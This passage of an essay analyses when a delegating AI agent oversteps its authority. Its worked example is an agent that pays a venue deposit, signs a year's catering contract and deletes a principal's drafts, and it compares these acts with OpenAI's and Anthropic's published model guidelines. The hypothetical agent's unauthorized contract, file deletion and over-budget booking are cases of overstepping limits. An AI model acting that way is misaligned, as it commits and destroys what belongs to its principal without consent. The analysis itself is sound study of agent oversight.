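A narrower permission would have avoided much of the problem. Yan suggests that a system could learn from repeated approvals and propose a limited rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient but still asking about new ones. For reversible actions, it could show a short countdown and go ahead unless the user cancels. A seller might let an agent answer questions about the keyboard but require it to ask before accepting an offer. A countdown would work poorly for the address, because the seller might not be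 looking at the screen.

Permission systems can also fail by tying approval to the wrong feature of an action. Benning's bikini order went through without her approval because it used store credit, and the approval link was meant for credit cards. According to the story Mint carried, she couldn't cancel the order and hoped to return it when it arrived. Store credit is worth less to her than cash because she can spend it in only one shop, but using it closes the same kind of option. The lack of an approval step for store credit was no evidence that she had authorized the purchase.

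A rule on all spending would have covered the store credit if the software had classified the purchase as spending, but software can't yet do this reliably. Separately from the user study, Yan built a system in which a language model sorts an agent's tools by what they can do, using their names and descriptions. In a simulation with "never" rules, the system failed to block 14 percent of the tools that a rule should have blocked and blocked 4 percent of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the first figure to 11 percent but raised the share of tools that triggered an unnecessary question or block to 7 percent.

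## One project judged by all three tests

The principal wanted a staff meeting for 40 people. She gave her agent a one-sentence instruction and a 12,000-dollar limit, but chose no permission settings. The agent paid a 900-dollar deposit, signed a year's catering contract and deleted five drafts. A reviewer judges each closure as of when the agent acted, so the fact that the meeting went well doesn't affect the judgment.

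### The deposit

Arranging a meeting requires booking a room, and venues customarily ask for deposits. On the scope view, the payment was therefore at least incidental to the task, and it was well within the limit.

Under the proportionality test, the deposit served the task and came to 7.5 percent of the budget. With a one-in-twenty chance of cancelling, the expected loss was only 45 dollars. The reviewer should still check whether the agent passed over an equally good room with a refundable deposit. If the log listed such a room at the same price, the deposit would fail this test and probably the approval test too, because the principal would be unlikely to have chosen the worse terms after seeing both.

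If there had been no such room, she would very likely have approved the booking, since someone who delegates a meeting expects to pay for the venue. The agent could easily have asked her before the hold ended, but not asking was at most careless, because "arrange" left little doubt that it was allowed to book.

### The catering contract

On the scope view, the contract was useful but not necessary, because the agent could have bought just this lunch for 2,400 dollars. The contract's 8,000-dollar minimum is within the 12,000-dollar budget, but that doesn't authorize it, because the principal offered the money for one meeting, not a year of lunches.

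The contract also fails on proportionality. It saved 240 dollars on this meal. If the meal counts towards the minimum, the principal still has to spend 5,840 dollars with the same caterer, which would buy about 2.7 more lunches of this size. Suppose that the 10 percent discount applies to everything she buys and that she will want either all of the remaining catering or none of it. If she wants it all, the contract saves her about 889 dollars over the year. If she wants none, she has paid 8,000 dollars for a lunch that would have cost 2,400, and has lost 5,600. The contract is a good bet only if the chance that she wants it all is above

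$$\frac{5{,}600}{5{,}600 + 889} \approx 0.86,$$

and nothing in her instruction suggested that she was planning any other events. This calculation is generous to the agent, because it counts savings on meals that weren't part of the task and ignores the cost of being unable to use another caterer.

On the approval view, the principal would probably refuse such a trade, and even if tempted, she would want to decide for herself.

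### The drafts

Deleting five rejected drafts wasn't necessary for the meeting. It would be incidental if assistants in her office normally deleted drafts at the end of a job, or if the agent had written them itself as working material. If she had written them, they were hers to keep or discard. Without evidence of a custom or of who wrote them, the deletion narrowly fails on the scope view.

Removing the five text files fails the proportionality test because the loss, though tiny, brought no gain. The files take up almost no space, and the agent could have left them where they were.

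Still, most principals would be more annoyed by a question about the drafts than by their deletion, so the deletion passes on the approval view unless the agent knew that this principal reuses old wording.

| Closure | Scope view | Proportionality view | Approval view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900-dollar deposit | Authorized | Authorized, if no equally good room was refundable | Authorized |
| 12-month catering contract | Overreach | Overreach | Overreach |
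| Deleting five drafts | Overreach, unless custom or authorship supports it | Overreach, but trivial | Authorized |

### Changing one fact at a time

If the principal had written "Look for a venue" instead of "Arrange a one-day staff meeting", all three verdicts on the deposit would change. On the scope view, she would have kept the choice of venue for herself. On the proportionality view, the agent could have recommended the room without paying the deposit, since the hold had two days left. The verdict on the approval view would change least, because she might still have been glad to have the room. But her wording would be the best evidence of whether she wanted to choose, and it would suggest that she did.

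Now suppose that she did write "arrange" and that the venue's hold lapses in ten minutes. The deposit was already authorized on every view, so no verdict changes. But no one can now complain that the agent should have waited for an answer, unless it caused the rush by leaving the booking until the last moment. The short hold doesn't help justify the catering contract, because lunch was still available at 2,400 dollars.

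The short hold matters more if she had only asked the agent to look. Paying would still be outside the task, but if this was the only suitable room in town and she couldn't answer before the hold expired, she might well have preferred risking 900 dollars to losing the room. The scope and approval views would then give different answers about a significant sum.

A history of similar contracts also affects the three views differently. Suppose the principal signed one with the same caterer last year and bought 9,000 dollars of food under it. The agent then has good reason to think she will use up the minimum, so the contract could pass on proportionality. She would also be more likely to approve, although she might want to compare caterers first. On the scope view, nothing has changed, because her own signature shows that she likes such contracts but not that she lets an agent sign them. If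 the agent had signed last year's contract with her knowledge and she hadn't objected, it would have a much better claim to authority.

If a backup of the drafts exists, the deletion hardly closes an option. It passes easily on the approval view, and a reviewer using proportionality has almost no loss to object to. On the scope view, however, the backup doesn't bring the deletion within the task, just as a right to cancel didn't bring an arbitration agreement within Dickerson's authority. The backup also counts in the agent's favor only if the agent knew about it. If it believed it was destroying the only copies, it took the same risk as if there were no backup.

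With a budget of 1,200 dollars, the 900-dollar deposit would take up three-quarters of the money, the same share as a 9,000-dollar deposit from the original budget. The agent would have 300 dollars left, or 7.50 dollars a person, for lunch and everything else. If the venue's remaining bill would push the total over the limit, the deposit would be overreach on the scope view, because it would commit the principal to a meeting the agent had no authority to buy. If 900 dollars was the full price of the room and the remaining 300 could pay for sandwiches, the deposit could still be within the task. But it would be doubtful on the other two views, because a budget that small suggests the principal couldn't easily bear the loss. The caterer's lunch would be over the limit even without the contract.

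### Four ways to combine the tests

The three views give the same result for the original deposit and the original contract, so any sensible combination of them does too. A reviewer needs a rule for the drafts and for a contract like the ones the principal has signed before.

She could ask only what the task included, on a reasonable reading, and use the other two views as evidence. It is then doubtful that the task included a 9,000-dollar deposit, because someone who asks for a one-day meeting seldom means to risk that much, and the agent should know it. This approach leaves the decision with the principal, whose words are already interpreted in light of her wishes under agency law.

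But it is harsh in some emergencies. An agent tidying a company's calendar finds a reminder that the company's web address expires in ten minutes. Renewing it costs 15 dollars, and nobody answers the agent's message. No reasonable reading of "tidy the calendar" includes renewing a web address, so the agent overreaches if it pays, although hardly any owner would want it to let the address expire. The reviewer can soften this judgment by recording that the agent had a good excuse, as courts have done for surgeons who treat unconscious patients.

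Requiring a closure to pass all three tests would protect the principal better against unwanted losses. An agent that misreads an instruction might still stop because the loss looks excessive, or because it has seen that the principal dislikes such losses. But this rule can also block what a principal has clearly decided. Suppose a man tells his agent to delete 20 years of his diaries, including every backup. The files take up little space and nobody could rewrite them, so a stranger would see a large loss and no gain. Under this rule, an agent that deleted them would fail the proportionality test and therefore overreach, even though the diaries are his and it did exactly what he asked.

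A majority vote avoids that result, since two of the three tests would pass the deletion. The case for voting is that every test makes mistakes and the other two can correct them. If each test were right 80 percent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right more often:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

The errors aren't independent, though. A reviewer who is impressed by a bargain will tend to think both that it was worth the loss and that the principal would have approved, so one opinion is counted twice. Suppose the agent booking the staff meeting finds a better venue that brings the total to 12,300 dollars, which is 300 dollars over the principal's written budget. The extra money would be well spent, and she would probably accept it. The booking would then pass two tests and be approved because of two guesses about her interests, even though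 it exceeds the limit she set.

The remaining possibility is to require clearer authority for larger closures. Custom is enough for a 900-dollar deposit, but a 9,000-dollar one needs some sign that the principal would take the risk, and a year's contract needs words that plainly cover it. This fits the law, which does not readily treat general wording as permission for gifts or waivers. It also lets explicit words authorize large losses, so the man can have his diaries deleted.

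The rule makes mistakes with small closures. If low stakes require very little authority, Emily's request for suggestions might be clear enough to authorize deleting a few promotions. The reviewer can prevent this by requiring some ground for every closure and by holding the agent to any limit the principal has set, even if the agent would exceed it only slightly. With those additions, the rule becomes a version of reading the task first, and it gives the best results of the four. An ordinary office habit of clearing out files would be enough to authorize deleting the drafts, but the agent could not sign a catering contract just because the principal had made similar ones before.

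### What developers tell their models to do

Developers who publish rules for their models also have to combine these tests. OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the spec is organized around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the spec, so a reviewer can't use it as evidence of what an agent did.

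The rule on spending applies the scope test. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a model booking a business trip to London must first propose a 4,000-dollar cap and a 24-hour deadline. It may not exceed those limits even to serve the user, so a 12,300-dollar staff meeting would break the same rule.

The rule leaves the scope of a task that nobody discussed in detail to judgment. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the principle, when introduced in September 2025, allowed "explicit or implicit agreement" on actions, subgoals and costs. Implicit agreement raises the same difficulties as implied authority. The London method would have helped with the staff meeting, because the agent would have sent the principal a short plan before starting. If the plan had listed a deposit, one lunch and the invitations, the agent would have had no basis for signing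 a year's contract. The plan probably wouldn't have mentioned the drafts, since few people would think to list them.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI also recommended recording the agreed scope in fields such as permitted tools, latest time and maximum cost. Such a record makes a reviewer's job easier, but checking the maximum cost alone isn't enough. Software that checked only the $12,000 cap would have allowed the catering contract, whose minimum is $8,000.

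OpenAI's guidance on side effects mostly applies proportionality. Under the 2025 text, models should prefer approaches that are easy to reverse, especially those they can reverse without the user's help. The text also suggests making a backup before an irreversible step, which would have preserved the drafts and taken only a few seconds. The guidance partly depends on approval too, because models must avoid "bad surprises", meaning unexpected and lasting harm from actions the user might not have intended. To apply this rule, a model has to judge what this user expected and how hard the harm would be to undo.

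The guidance doesn't specify how much weight a model should give each consideration. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a rubric for gray areas, which models must balance against finishing the task quickly and effectively. Two careful models could therefore reach different decisions about whether to pay the 900-dollar deposit immediately, and the guidance could be used to defend either decision.

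The new version also lowers the guidance from a root-level rule, which no user could override, to a user-level rule, which a user can override explicitly. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change but mentions an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference because of what users could already do. The new level suits a limit based on proportion, since a developer has little reason to forbid a risk that the principal has explicitly accepted.

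One of OpenAI's examples from 2025 sets a stricter standard than any of the three tests. A user asks the model to unsubscribe him from newsletters he doesn't read and to delete promotional emails from the last six months. In the approved response, the model offers to show him the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model starts deleting in bulk without showing what it will affect or asking about borderline cases. But the user asked the model to delete those promotions, so an agent that deleted only them would have stayed within its authority. The example shows what a careful assistant would do, and a reviewer shouldn't treat every departure from it as overreach.

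The new version addresses approval in a passage that thezvi quotes. OpenAI wants a model to help users reflect on choices they might regret, such as sending an angry email, but not to treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This rejects the strongest form of the approval view, which holds that a correct prediction is enough on its own.

Predictions are still useful for filling gaps. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers may rely on the user's earlier remark that she wants predictable hours, if it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it. That works well for a comparison, because she can ask the model to redo it. If the agent were paying a non-refundable deposit, she would have to see the assumption before it paid.

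Facts about the user can also give the model reason to pause before carrying out a clear instruction. thezvi describes a user who tells the model to find a nearby restaurant and order chicken pad thai if it costs less than $20. An old order confirmation in the user's email mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should find the restaurant but ask about the allergy before ordering. The instruction authorized the order, but the approval test gives the model a reason to stop, because it has read something that would probably matter to the user. OpenAI leaves the model to judge which facts in a long history are important enough to ask about.

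In two more of Clubic's examples, an instruction covers less than its words suggest. A model may pay a supplier's recurring invoices of under 5,000 dollars without asking, but it must stop if the supplier's bank details change. The permission depended on the money going to the usual supplier, and the new details make that doubtful. In the other, a user wants a 150-dollar ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travelers. The model may not invent a death in the family, because "by any means" doesn't authorize lying to the airline. It also may not pay the fee, even though the sum is modest, because the user only asked to get rid of it. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

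These cases are fairly easy, and thezvi complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and teach little about difficult cases. A changed bank account, for example, is a familiar sign of fraud. An example about whether a model should sign a discounted contract, or delete files that nobody seemed to want, would show more about how OpenAI ranks the tests when they disagree.

Anthropic leaves more to the model's own judgment, if thezvi is right that its constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue where OpenAI sets rules of action. *Claude's Constitution* describes the model in terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom", and Anthropic treats the document as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that it set out its reasons at length along with its intentions.

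An emphasis on character resembles agency law's reliance on a reasonable person in the agent's position. It can help with closures that nobody thought to mention. Even without a rule about drafts, one can ask what a considerate assistant would do with five old ones, and it would probably leave them alone. But this test is harder for a reviewer to check than a spending cap, because two considerate assistants might disagree about the deposit.

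Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude, while OpenAI says the Model Spec is mainly for people, including its users. A user who has read the rules might fairly expect an agent to follow them, so they would be part of the background to her instructions. But most people who ask an agent to arrange a staff meeting have probably read neither document. A developer can make its agent more cautious than the principal asked, but the developer can't authorize the agent on her behalf to sign a year's catering contract.
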